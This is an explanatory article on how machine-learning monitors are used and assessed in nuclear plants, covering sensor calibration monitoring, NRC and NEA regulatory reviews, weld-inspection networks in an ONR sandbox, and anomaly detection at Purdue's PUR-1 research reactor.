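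An early program from EPRI, the Instrumentation and Calibration Monitoring Program (ICMP), reduces spillover by giving more weight to sensors that agree with one another. It counts how many of the other sensors each one matches to within a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.10, the fourth sensor still matches all three others at month 9 and distorts the average as much as it would without the weighting. By month 12 it matches none of them, so its weight drops to zero and its full drift of 0.12 appears in the residual.

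The NRC review measures robustness by dividing the change in a sensor's estimate by the change in its reading. This ratio is zero if a fault in the sensor doesn't affect the estimate, and one if the estimate changes as much as the reading, in which case the residual (the difference between the two) never grows. A plain average of four sensors has a ratio of 0.25, so a sensor has to drift by about 0.13 before its residual reaches the upper limit of 0.094.

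Accuracy on healthy data is a poor test of a monitor. A model that copied every reading straight to its output would have no error on such data, but it would never find a fault.

Averaging also fails when all the sensors drift together, because the average drifts with them. This happened at Millstone 3 in Connecticut in 1987, when oil slowly leaked from a group of pressure transmitters and they all drifted in the same direction. The plant stayed within its design limits, and no other case was known when the review was written. Manual calibration would not have caught the drift until the next outage either.

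A model that also uses other kinds of sensor may detect a fault shared by all the pressure sensors sooner. In a pressurised-water reactor, a tank called the pressuriser holds steam and water together, so its temperature determines its pressure. If the pressure really fell by 0.12 megapascals, the temperature would fall by about 0.6°C. If all four pressure sensors show the fall but the thermometers show no change, the pressure sensors are suspect.

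### Three models compared

The review compares three models that can combine different kinds of sensor.

The Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), from Argonne National Laboratory, is based on similarity. It stores a representative set of past plant states, each a full list of readings, as the columns of a matrix A. Its estimate for the current readings x is

x̂ = A · (Aᵀ ⊗ A)⁻¹ · (Aᵀ ⊗ x)

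where ⊗ stands for a similarity function used in place of ordinary multiplication. The last factor scores how closely the current readings resemble each stored state. The middle factor corrects for stored states that resemble one another. The result is a weighted mixture of states the plant has actually been in, and an engineer who doubts an estimate can look up which ones contributed most.

An autoassociative neural network learns to reproduce its own inputs. Designers make its middle hidden layer very narrow so that the network cannot just copy them. With 20 sensors and four neurons in that layer, for example, the network has to summarise 20 readings in four numbers and rebuild all 20 from them. Four numbers can capture how the readings normally move together but hold little information about one sensor's departure from that pattern, so the rebuilt value for that sensor tends to stay near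 the correct one.

Non-linear partial least squares (NLPLS) uses a separate model for each sensor and leaves that sensor out of the model's inputs. Drift in a sensor therefore cannot affect that sensor's estimate, although it can still affect the estimates for other sensors.

| | MSET | Autoassociative network | NLPLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to build** | Minutes | A few days | A few hours |
| **Consistency** | Good with suitable settings | Networks with different starting weights can disagree on new data | Good, even when readings are closely correlated |
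| **Number of sensors** | No fixed limit | Usually about 30 | No fixed limit |
| **Strongly non-linear relationships** | Handles them well | Handles them well | Less accurate |
| **New plant conditions** | Add stored states | Retrain all or part of the network | Retrain, or add another model |

The network's main strength was handling non-linear relationships, but this mattered little because the relationships between plant sensors were mostly close to linear. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway found that the network and NLPLS performed about equally well, but the network took three days to build and NLPLS took half a day. Halden developed its own monitor between 1995 and 2000, according to *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Using PEANO*. The monitor first used autoassociative networks and later switched to NLPLS.

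There is less evidence about how MSET compares with the others. In 1996, MSET and two types of neural network were tested against each other on data from the Crystal River plant in Florida. The review calls MSET clearly the most advanced system of its time, but funding ran out before anyone formally assessed the results.

None of the three is reliable on readings outside its tested range. Later work examined the assumptions behind such models more closely. The second volume of *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008) covers the theory, and *Application of On-Line Monitoring Techniques to Nuclear Plant Data* summarises six case studies of how choices made in building a model affect its performance.

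### What the NRC accepted in 2000

In 1998, EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate each safety-related sensor as rarely as once every eight years, instead of once per fuel cycle, if on-line monitoring checked the sensors between calibrations. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor from each redundant group at every outage, in rotation, along with any that the monitor had flagged. With four sensors in a group and a two-year fuel cycle, each sensor's turn would come every eight years.

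The NRC raised four objections. The most important for a protection system is that a plant at full power shows how a sensor behaves at only one point. Monitoring a sensor at 15.5 megapascals gives little information about its accuracy at 16.5, where the trip has to happen. The NRC also objected that the model's estimates were less accurate than the reference values used in manual calibration, that nobody could trace the estimates' accuracy to national standards, and that technicians would inspect the instruments less often.

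EPRI and several plant operators asked the agency to judge the method as a whole. They argued that a slightly less accurate check could be better if it happened far more often, and that one sensor per group would still get a traceable calibration at each outage. Staff from V.C. Summer in South Carolina said they had used ICMP for eight years and found that its benefits far outweighed any loss of safety.

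In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring, concluding that it gives more assurance over a whole fuel cycle than one calibration per outage. It set 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to calibrate less often. The plant must put a numerical bound on every uncertainty in the model's estimates and include it in the monitoring limits or the set-point calculation. While a residual is within the lower limit, there must be high confidence (95%/95%) that the sensor has drifted no more than the set-point calculation allows. The plant must add an allowance for monitoring at a single point, and normally has to exclude instruments that always sit near one end of their range. It must also isolate the monitoring equipment from the protection channels, and test the software with simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled check.

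None of the 14 requirements mentions spillover by name. The closest one requires the algorithm to distinguish a drifting instrument from a real change in the plant. The requirement to bound every uncertainty also applies, because an estimate distorted by a bad sensor is less certain than one from healthy data.

The final evaluation covered less than its later reputation suggests, because it neither reviewed nor endorsed any algorithm. In 2025, Dennis presented the NRC working group's response to the gap assessment and listed the evaluation, along with the 2006 review, among "previous evaluations" of machine learning that can inform requirements for modern AI. EPRI had presented MSET to NRC staff in February 2000 (Olshan, 2000, *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report*), but each plant still had to justify its own choice of algorithm when it applied to change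 its technical specifications, the operating rules attached to its licence. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) offered help with this, including an acceptance test for the MSET software that plants could repeat as a periodic check.

The NRC could approve the concept without examining a model because the monitor takes no part in a trip. The four channels still vote, and the set point is unchanged. The monitor also has advantages that a network that trips the reactor lacks. Its results arrive every few months, so engineers have time to question them. It is trained on data from normal operation, the same conditions in which it is used, so it doesn't depend on simulated accidents. Each outage also provides a real test, because a technician calibrates a sensor and can compare the result with the model's last assessment of it.

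Calibrating less often still carries the risk that the model wrongly passes drifting sensors in all four channels, in which case the trip could come too late in every channel. The rotation limits how long this could last, because a drift common to the whole group should show up in whichever sensor is calibrated at the next outage.

### Which plants adopted it

The simplest methods, based on averaging, got furthest in practice. The NRC review reports that Électricité de France, with its regulator's approval, introduced a form of averaging similar to ICMP at all 54 of its stations, and that it detected drift early and saved money. Sizewell B also used averaging, supplied by the American company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS). The plant had more to gain than most because its two protection systems give it at least twice as many redundant sensors as a typical American plant. Its owner,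 British Energy, planned to start cautiously by extending the calibration interval for one sensor per fuel cycle. A later report in the NRC's files gives British Energy's goal as nearly 2,500 transmitters, many of them on the steam side of the plant.

American plants tried the more elaborate models but were slower to change their calibration schedules. EPRI's programme tested MSET-based software at six plants. Palo Verde in Arizona used a similar product on all three of its reactors, where it detected a failed temperature sensor and a failing seal on a coolant pump. Detecting the failing seal was useful, but it shows why the NRC wanted algorithms to distinguish instrument faults from changes in the plant, since both produce residuals. In 2005, Palo Verde's owner had not decided whether the savings justified a licence amendment, while the V.C. Summer plant was preparing to apply for one.

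In 2004, an intellectual property dispute led EPRI's software supplier to replace MSET with another similarity-based algorithm, two years after EPRI published its guidance on verifying the MSET software.

AMS later submitted its own report on extending calibration intervals. NRC staff assessed it under the existing criteria for protection systems and guidance on instrument set points, and the agency approved it in 2021.

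The 2006 review suggested that regulators might prefer methods based on redundant sensors because they are simpler. An assessor can check an average of the sensor readings by hand. The main weakness of averaging is common drift, which is also a weakness of manual calibration.

### The RegLab exercise

Twenty-five years after the NRC's evaluation, regulators and industry looked at a much broader kind of monitoring. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, runs RegLab, a project in which regulators, plant operators and developers work through a hypothetical use of new technology before anyone applies for a licence. An earlier pilot covered AI that plans maintenance or writes safety documents, according to NEA slides published by the NRC. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025 for the first full exercise.

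NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a use case in which AI monitors real-time data from many sensors for behaviour that departs from what operators expect. Its aims were to detect plant faults early, understand and manage changing risks, schedule maintenance according to risk, and "justify plant actions that enable operations closer to the limits". Participants wrote a mock case that covered safety, security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops.

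The argument for the technology was that it could improve safety margins, catch deviations earlier and cut operating costs. These benefits do not all need the same evidence. Early detection is the most similar to calibration monitoring, because a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than it was without the AI, as long as the plant has kept its other checks. Operating closer to the limits, however, means giving up some of the plant's margin based on the AI's output. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants responded to this aim by stressing the need for diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested confirming the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second analysis alongside a conventional one.

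The report, published in April 2026, concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a demand for AI systems to "show their working" with quantified, auditable justifications. These would help an engineer judge a particular alarm, but would not reveal faults for which the system raised no alarm.

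Participants also wanted independent checks on the training data and records of where it came from. They had mixed feelings about live plant data, which could help both regulators and operators but might also change who is legally responsible or what regulators expect. Some of their other worries, such as workers losing their jobs or skills, apply in any industry.

The report recommends working groups to develop guidance on subjects including validation, uncertainty and the limits within which an AI system may operate. The NRC was able to set a numerical standard in 2000 because the set-point calculation already gave a permitted drift for each sensor. No equivalent figure exists for "behaviour that departs from what operators expect", so someone has to decide how large a departure matters before anyone can measure how well the AI detects it. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab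 Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a second exercise, held in Korea, whose report was still to come.

### When the model declines to judge

RegLab's participants suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI system from operating beyond the conditions it was trained on. Halden's monitor already had a similar safeguard, a module that reports low confidence when readings leave the training range or several estimates are poor at once. The model can then give no result instead of an unreliable one.

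When a calibration monitor's model gives no result, the consequences are modest and engineers can calculate them. If this happens at one of the quarterly checks, the sensor goes six months without a result. To allow for that, the plant in the earlier example could use only 12/18 of its drift allowance, or 0.08 megapascals, and the upper limit would fall from 0.094 to 0.073. More sensors would then need attention although nothing was seriously wrong with them. If the model gave no result for longer, technicians could go back to calibrating by hand.

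Accuracy figures are also harder to interpret when a model can withhold a verdict. A model that gives a verdict on only half the checks, and is right in 99% of those, may be less useful than one that gives a verdict on every check and is right in 97%. An accuracy requirement therefore also needs to limit the share of checks on which the model may give no verdict.

Staying silent when readings leave the training range is riskier for a monitor that looks for plant faults than for one that checks instruments, because unfamiliar readings may be the first sign of a fault. To avoid missing faults, the monitor would have to raise a separate alarm for unfamiliar readings, but operators would then also get alarms after harmless changes, such as a new arrangement of valves.

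If a network in a protection system withholds judgement, the plant has to count that as a vote either to trip the reactor or not to. Four copies of the network would usually withhold judgement together, because the same conditions would take them all outside the range they were tested on. Counting these as votes to trip would shut the reactor down whenever conditions were unusual but safe, while counting them as votes not to trip would remove the network's protection in accidents its developers had not foreseen.

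## Networks that inspect welds

Welds join the pipes and vessels that hold radioactive water, and a hidden defect can grow into a leak. Radiographers examine images of the welds for pores, wormholes (long, narrow gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the weld metal has not bonded with the pipe. A network that inspects welds needs examples of these defects to learn from, unlike calibration monitors, which learn from normal operation, but manufacturers of nuclear pipework produce few defective welds.

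This task was one of two cases in the regulatory sandbox that ONR ran from September 2025 to March 2026. Like RegLab, the sandbox examined proposed uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, supplied the weld case. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new plant.

### From film to decision

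A pore or gap absorbs less radiation than solid metal, so it leaves a dark patch on the film. A scanner turns the film into a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Convolutional networks, the usual type for such images, slide small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies a patch of pixels by its weights and adds up the results.

A filter might have three rows and three columns, with weights of 1 in the top and bottom rows and −2 in the middle row. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the matching weight and adds the products. Over evenly grey metal, the sum is 0. When a dark horizontal line with brightness 0.2 fills the middle row and the surrounding metal has brightness 0.8, the sum is 6 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = 3.6. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to design the filters. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into larger patterns, and the last layer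 gives a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a defect.

In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends pulses of sound into the metal, and software arranges the echoes from successive positions into an image that the same kind of network can analyze. Stainless steel is difficult to inspect because the metal itself produces many echoes. *Reliable defect detection using machine learning for ultrasonic inspection*, a thesis from Aalto University in Finland, found enough noise in scans of stainless steel welds to hide flaws.

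The sandbox design uses two networks in sequence. The first sorts films into "cleared" and "with defects", and the second sorts the defects into "acceptable" and "actionable". A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The target has to apply to the two networks together, since either can miss a defect. If each flags 95% of actionable defects and their errors are independent, together they flag about 90%. At 90% each, they would flag only 81%.

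How much an inspection relies on a network depends on which data people still examine. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), distinguishes four roles. A network can check data that a person has already analysed, alert a person who still reads everything, choose which areas the person reads, or work alone. The sandbox design lies between the last two roles, because most cleared films never reach a radiographer. ENIQ concludes that a network needs qualification, a formal demonstration that the inspection is fit for its purpose, in every role. Even in the first role, the network's results may influence the person whose analysis it checks.

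### What a missed defect and a false alarm cost

If the network misses a defect, the weld goes into service and may leak. A false alarm takes up a radiographer's time and, if the radiographer agrees with it, a sound weld is repaired. In its guide to software that helps people find defects in radiographs, the standards body ASTM (2021) considers false alarms less critical than missed defects. Developers can make one error rarer and the other more common by moving the threshold, the score above which the network reports a defect.

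Suppose that 50 of 10,000 films show an actionable defect, and treat the two networks as one classifier. The results might look like this.

| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 99.60% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 99.35% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 5 | 300 | 96.95% |
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 1,500 | 84.99% |

The most accurate setting misses 60% of the defects because accuracy depends mostly on the sound films, which make up 99.5% of the total. At a threshold of 0.2 the classifier detects 90% of the defects, but only 45 of its 345 alarms are real. A radiographer who reviews so many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

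Reviewing a sample of the cleared films gives little protection. If a radiographer checks 2% of them, or about 200 films, each missed defect has a 2% chance of being in the sample. Even at the 0.9 threshold, where the classifier misses 30 defects, more than half the total, there is a 55% chance that the sample contains none of them. A radiographer who makes no mistakes could therefore still fail to detect the problem. Mixing in films with known defects would be a stronger check.

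*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) prices such errors for welds outside the nuclear industry. It assumes that a manual check costs £350 and that a failure caused by the most serious type of defect costs about £97,500 on average. At £350 a check, lowering the threshold in the example from 0.2 to 0.05 costs £421,400 and finds four more defects, at about £105,000 each. The lower threshold is worthwhile if the average missed defect costs more than that.

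Di Francesco and colleagues compared manual inspection, full automation and a hybrid in which an inspector checks the films where the network reports a serious defect. The hybrid was cheapest for sound welds, and manual inspection was cheapest for every type of defective weld. If all defect types were equally common, the hybrid cost less overall than manual inspection when more than about 84.5% of welds were sound. The comparison assumed that the inspector never makes mistakes, which favours manual inspection.

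The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of failure. With the same error rates, it would rise to about 98% sound welds if failures were ten times as expensive, and to about 99.8% if they were a hundred times as expensive. With the example's 99.5% sound welds, the hybrid would save money in the first case but not in the second.

### Probability of detection

Inspection engineers do not normally use overall accuracy. They measure the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size, and plot it as a curve. To draw the curve, they inspect defects of known size, record each as found or missed, and fit a formula such as

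POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))

where a is the size and b₀ and b₁ are numbers that best fit the results. If b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 3.17, with sizes in millimetres, the inspection finds half of the 1 mm defects, 90% of the 2 mm defects and 97% of the 3 mm defects.

The defect size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90, and in this example it is 2 mm. Because the curve comes from a limited number of defects, engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence bound for it. The size at which that bound reaches 90% is called a90/95. It might be 2.6 mm here, and would be closer to 2 mm with more test defects. According to conference slides by Extende (2023), a supplier of inspection software, each curve covers one inspection technique, one component, one type of defect and one test procedure.

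If the defects are all one size, the formula for failure-free tests used at Sizewell B gives the number needed to test an inspection. An inspection that finds 29 out of 29 has shown with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such defects, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If it misses one, the test needs 46 defects in total. Both numbers are much smaller than the 4,603 tests for a protection system, because an inspection is allowed to miss one defect in ten, and that failure rate would be unacceptable for a system that has to trip the reactor.

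Even 29 defects can be hard to find. If one film in 200 shows an actionable defect, engineers need about 5,800 films to collect 29 of them. Collecting 29 for each combination of three defect types and four pipe thicknesses would take 348 defects, or about 70,000 films. Several thousand real films are plenty for measuring false alarms but may contain barely enough defects to support one claim about detection.

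Engineers qualifying conventional inspections avoid much of this work by reasoning about physics. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines trials on deliberately flawed test pieces with a technical justification, a written case that draws on theory, modelling and experience. ENIQ acknowledges that demonstrating performance statistically for all defects is not always practical because it takes so many defects. If engineers can show that a small, badly angled crack reflects the least sound, a few cracks of that kind can represent many that are easier to detect.

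This reasoning is weaker for a network, which may miss a large defect with an unusual shape but find a small, familiar one. A POD curve can hide such failures because its formula has detection improving with defect size. ENIQ expects the case for a network to rely more on experiments and less on physics, and warns that the usual worst-case defects may need adjusting. A network therefore needs more test defects than a conventional procedure. An advantage of a network is that it gives the same answer to the same image every time, while even experienced inspectors' answers vary.

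### Results with real and synthetic defects

The network that Di Francesco and colleagues tested shows how a pooled detection rate can mislead. It classified 94% of the 246 test films correctly. It raised false alarms on five of the 77 sound welds and reported a defect on 160 of the 169 defective ones.

| Type of defect | Reported as defective | Detection rate | 90% detection shown with 95% confidence? |
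|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking | 62 of 64 | 97% | Yes |
| Lack of penetration | 60 of 60 | 100% | Yes |
| Porosity | 38 of 45 | 84% | No |
| All defects | 160 of 169 | 95% | Yes |

The network would meet the sandbox's overall target for defects while missing about one porous weld in six. Welding standards accept some porosity, so not every miss matters, but a target for "actionable defects" has to hold for each type separately. Defects were also more common in the test set, at 69% of films, than they would be on a production line. At the same false-alarm rate, 9,950 sound films would produce about 650 false alarms.

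Researchers often make up for the shortage of real defects in nuclear welds with synthetic ones. One method copies the echo of a real crack into scans of undamaged metal, varying its position and size. Instructors already used these "virtual flaws" to train human inspectors. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) trained a network on them and reported that it outperformed human inspectors by a significant margin. The Aalto thesis also used virtual flaws, and its network performed well on scans of a weld that was not in its training data.

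Both results are encouraging for reading noisy scans, but neither measures how many natural defects a network would find in a working plant. A thousand images made from ten cracks provide evidence about the variation among only ten cracks, in the same way that many readings from one simulated pipe break count as a single test. Inserting cracks into images can also leave traces that people tend to ignore but a network may learn to detect instead of the cracks. The network would then score well on any test whose images were made the same way.

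Full simulation can produce a wider variety of defects. Sheehan, Miorelli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for characterising weld defects with a network trained on simulated ultrasound, in *Investigation of a Deep Learning Methodology for Automatic Detection and Characterization*. One of them works for the French plant operator EDF. Simulated defects raise the same doubts as simulated accidents, but they are easier to check because weld engineers can make real cracks in test pieces and compare the scans.

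### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes one way to organise the evidence. The method has six stages, which run alongside development and each contribute part of a safety case. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The sandbox partners studied AMLAS as an example from another industry. It would apply to the weld classifier as follows.

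The first stage, scoping, links the network to the hazard. The evidence is a hazard analysis that traces a missed defect to a possible leak and lists whatever else could prevent the leak, such as a pressure test or a second inspection. AMLAS takes the plant's safety requirements and acceptable level of risk as given, so if the plant's safety case is vague about how much it relies on the inspection, the later stages cannot correct that.

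In the second stage, engineers turn the safety requirement into measurable requirements for the network. AMLAS always requires both performance and robustness, which here means detecting defects well across different exposures, scanners and pipe thicknesses. The sandbox target covers only part of this and sets no limit on false alarms, so a program that reported an actionable defect on every film would meet it.

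Data management, the third stage, is the weakest for welds. The developers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. Complete data are hard to collect because every combination of defect, size, thickness and exposure needs examples. Accuracy depends on the labels, and a radiographer's opinion does not prove that a defect exists. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which a network made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of a majority vote. Cutting a weld open gives stronger evidence but destroys the weld. AMLAS allows synthetic data if the developers can show that the differences from real data do not matter for safety, but showing this requires some real defects, which are scarce.

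In the sandbox case, the developers trained and tested the networks on images of each type of defect but no normal images, according to ONR. The test therefore cannot measure how often the networks raise false alarms on films without defects, which would be most films in production. The networks can still learn something about sound welds, because a film of a defect also shows the sound metal around it. Sound welds are plentiful, so images of them should be easy to add.

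In the fourth stage, training, the developers log their choices, including the threshold, and use the internal test set to pick a network. The main danger is overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. If most films of defective welds came from one laboratory's scanner and most films of sound welds from another's, the network could score well by recognising the scanner. The log helps a reviewer ask about overfitting but does not rule it out.

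In verification, the fifth stage, people independent of the developers test the finished network on data the developers have never seen, with an emphasis on difficult cases. Training and verification both need examples of the same rare defects, so if verification needs 29 real examples of each kind, those 29 cannot be used for training. Formal verification can supplement the tests by proving that small changes in pixel values never alter the result for a given film. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such proofs are hard to relate to real conditions. A guarantee that covers only tiny changes in brightness gives a radiographer little assurance about an underexposed film.

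In the sixth stage, deployment, the operator installs the network, tests the whole inspection process and checks that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, for example after a change of film or scanner. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a trial in which decisions still rest on the existing method, so radiographers would continue to read every film while the network ran alongside.

After that, ENIQ recommends watching the false-alarm rate as an early warning. A decline in performance should show up there first because sound welds vastly outnumber defective ones. In the example, a rise in the rate from 3% to 6% would mean about 60 false alarms per thousand films instead of 30, which a plant would notice quickly. A thousand films contain only about five defects, too few to reveal a similar decline in detection. But the false-alarm rate gives no warning if the network fails to respond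 to a new kind of defect.

### What the sandboxes concluded

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, published in 2023, describes an earlier pilot that considered an AI system to advise on what to inspect or, in a stronger role, decide what inspectors could leave out. Human inspectors had about a 90% probability of detection. The participants concluded that nobody could yet claim a numerical reliability for an AI component. They advised that, where the consequences are significant, the safety case should assume that the component fails every time.

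The later sandbox's 90% target is a numerical claim of this kind. Counting the defects detected in a test can support the claim for similar defects, but the safety case requires it to hold for defects in future welds. If the operator follows the 2023 advice, it claims no safety credit for the defects the classifier finds, and other measures have to keep the plant safe. The classifier might still save money, but it could not replace an inspection on which the safety case depends.

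In 2026 ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approach would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. British regulation sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them, so no rule requires a human to read each film. ONR based its finding on limited information and said that safety would depend on the detailed design and use of each system. The report is neither an approval nor a formal regulatory position, and an independent team would assess any real application. ONR plans to review progress with the partners about a year after the project.

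The sandbox also found that operators need enough expertise to judge a supplier's network, because they remain legally responsible for it. Moving a network to another application requires a new assessment, even if the task looks similar. Staff must also keep their skills, which is a particular problem in weld inspection because radiographers who read only a fraction of the films will get less practice but must still catch the network's mistakes. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them once operating experience shows that they are unnecessary.

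The other sandbox case, nuclear waste, raised similar questions. One network would analyse how drops of radioactive sludge deform and recommend how far an operator should fill a container. Another would pick out intermediate-level items from low-level waste. Current networks detect about 80% of these items. The manual process has miscategorised none, and the aim is to match that while working faster. A conventional gamma-ray detector would check the items the network picks out and catch its false alarms, but the roughly 20% of intermediate-level items it misses would need a separate check.

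## The PUR-1 research reactor: recognising abnormal events and explaining the result

Unlike a radiographer, who can look again at the film of a weld, an operator who doubts a network's diagnosis of a running reactor may have only minutes to check it against dozens of changing readings. Researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have worked on this problem at PUR-1, a research reactor in a pool of water. Its licence limits it to 10 kilowatts of heat, about 300,000 times less than a large power reactor produces, so experiments there carry little risk. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first American reactor licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control. Researchers can record more than 2,000 parameters from it every second.

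### A trip that fails

Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, asked whether a program could identify the cause when an operator presses the trip button and the reactor keeps running. The NRC funded the work. The eight simulated events were a working trip; a trip disabled by an attacker; a trip disabled by a malfunction; false data in one, two or three readings; and heavy or light flooding of the monitoring network with traffic. Combinations of these gave 14 system states, one normal and 13 abnormal.

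The normal data came from the reactor between August 2022 and June 2023. They consist of 200,000 complete sets of readings from 67 plant signals, or 13.4 million values, and a smaller set from 11 signals that describe network traffic. To simulate a failed trip without disabling the trip on a running reactor, the researchers took a 26-minute stretch of normal operation, changed the trip button's indication to "pressed" every 20 seconds and left everything else unchanged. For the false-data events, they replaced up to three readings with ones from a successful trip, which hid the failure. The flooding was real network traffic, but it did not affect the plant readings.

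They compared five learning methods, none a deep network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, in which each answer determines the next question. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both compare a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold, but choose the weights differently. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each reading as though the readings were unrelated. One test used 1,603 normal and 1,603 abnormal examples, which each method had to tell apart using plant and network signals together. The rates below are calculated from the published scores.

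| Method | Abnormal examples detected | False alarms on normal examples | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 6% | 83% |
| Naive Bayes | 44% | 0% | 72% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93% | 75% | 59% |

For the full task, Dahm and colleagues chained three random forests. The first classifies the reactor's state as normal or abnormal from plant signals, and the second checks network signals for flooding. If the first raises an alarm, the third checks whether someone has falsified the readings. The first forest detected 1,246 of 1,252 abnormal examples and raised no false alarms on 37,560 normal ones. The other two made no errors.

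The complete chain sorted 11,023 examples into six classes and made two mistakes. It classified one case of a malfunction with flooding as normal operation, and one case of flooding alone as flooding with false data. But the classes were very uneven. Only three test examples had false data without flooding, and only six had flooding alone.

### Results on events outside the training data

The researchers then tried a combination that was missing from the training data, with false readings on two other channels while traffic flooded the network. The first forest missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal examples, or 23%. Its overall accuracy was still 98.9%, because normal examples outnumbered abnormal ones by about 19 to one. The second forest again made no errors. The third had a perfect score on familiar events, but it classified all 7,522 examples it received in this test as falsified and was wrong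 about 5,981 of them.

The familiar events were also an easier test than they appear from the numbers. Each example is a 20-second window that starts one second after the previous one, so neighbouring examples share 19 seconds of data. As with the readings from a single pipe break in the Sizewell B tests, thousands of overlapping windows count as only a few independent trials. The falsified recordings covered 13 trips. Even if a detector caught all 13 and each counted as an independent trial, this would show with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 79% of such events.

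The way the data were edited also makes it unclear from the scores what a program has learned. The false "pressed" indication recurs every 20 seconds, so every 20-second window contains one. A program could score perfectly by learning the sensible rule, that the button is pressed and the power has not fallen, or by learning to spot the regular edit.

Dahm and colleagues name further limits. They assumed that an attacker could not reach the sensors or the machine-learning system. Plant and network signals arrive at different rates, which makes them hard to combine, and flooding the network can interrupt the plant data just when the program needs them. The number of possible states also grows exponentially as events combine, so no training set will contain them all. The chain also cannot distinguish a malfunction from an attack that disables the trip without falsifying readings or flooding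 the network, because it outputs "other" for both.

### What "over 90% accuracy" would mean for a trip

PUR-1's digital twin, a set of computer models that run alongside the reactor and update with its readings, includes this kind of event detection. Theos and colleagues list 12 requirements for such twins in nuclear settings, including that they be more than 90% accurate and that they be explainable, with uncertainty estimates. Over a full operating cycle, the twin's estimate of reactor power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, so it just met the accuracy target.

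A trip could not work with errors of that size. In the earlier pressure example, a measurement error of 10% would lower the set point from 16.5 to about 15.0 megapascals. Normal pressure is 15.5, so the reactor could not run at its normal pressure. The set point has to allow for the worst-case error, which would be even larger. If 90% instead means the share of events that a detector recognises, the detector fails on one demand in ten, whereas Sizewell B's computers were allowed to fail on no more than one in 1,000.

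The figure also depends on what the researchers compare the output with. One of the twin's surrogate models estimates how neutrons are distributed through the core. It differed from the simulation used to train it by 3.6% on average, though by up to 70% in places. It differed from measurements taken with gold foils around the core by 17.8% on average. The model therefore meets a 90% requirement only when compared with the simulation.

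A 90% target can still be reasonable for the twin's role, which is to advise operators. The reactor's safety system works independently of the twin, which can send commands only to a separate test rod. The twin must finish each update within one second, the length of the reactor's data cycle. Encrypted transmission takes 390 milliseconds on average, which leaves 610 milliseconds for everything else, and the three-dimensional neutron display sometimes took longer than that. For a protection function, the timing would have to be based on the longest transmission time rather than the average.

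### Pointing to sensors and times

If an alarm indicates only that something is abnormal, the operator has to search through all the readings. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, built a network meant to indicate which sensors have abnormal readings and when. It monitors PUR-1's four radiation detectors and two neutron signals that indicate the reactor's power. Like the autoassociative networks that check plant instruments, it learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It was trained on about 50,000 seconds of data from real operation.

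What it adds is attention, a method that language models also use. The network computes a score sⱼ for each part of its input and turns the scores into weights,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The next stage receives the parts multiplied by their weights, which means that a part with a higher weight has more influence there. This network has one set of weights for the sensors as a whole and another for each sensor at each second. On normal data, both sets were nearly uniform.

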